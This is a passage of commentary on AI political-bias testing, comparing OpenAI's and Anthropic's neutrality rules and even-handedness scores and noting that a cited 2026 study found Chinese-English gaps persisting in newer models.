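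OpenAI's 2025 test of political bias focused on American English. According to *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*, the company acknowledged that bias can vary by language but said early results showed the same main axes of bias across regions. This is weak reassurance, because a model can show the same type of bias in two languages while favouring opposite sides.

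Anthropic's rules for Claude, as AINews lists them, include using neutral terminology and representing several perspectives where there is no consensus. The terminology rule works only if a neutral term exists, which is doubtful for *tongyi*. Fortune (2025) reports that in Anthropic's own test of even-handedness, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 97%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), published by the automated news site The Stochastic Parrot, gives a score of 99% for three newer Claude models.

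A model can be even-handed between political sides without being consistent between languages. For example, it could treat American conservatives and liberals alike in both Chinese and English but describe Taiwan differently in each. Anthropic first measured the gap in accuracy between English and several languages with little training text in its report on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but this bears on factual consistency, not political consistency.

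The closest thing to a test of these promises across languages is an outside study, the 2026 repeat of Waight and colleagues' comparison. The gap between Chinese and English remained in both companies' newer models, although both companies had already published rules on political neutrality.
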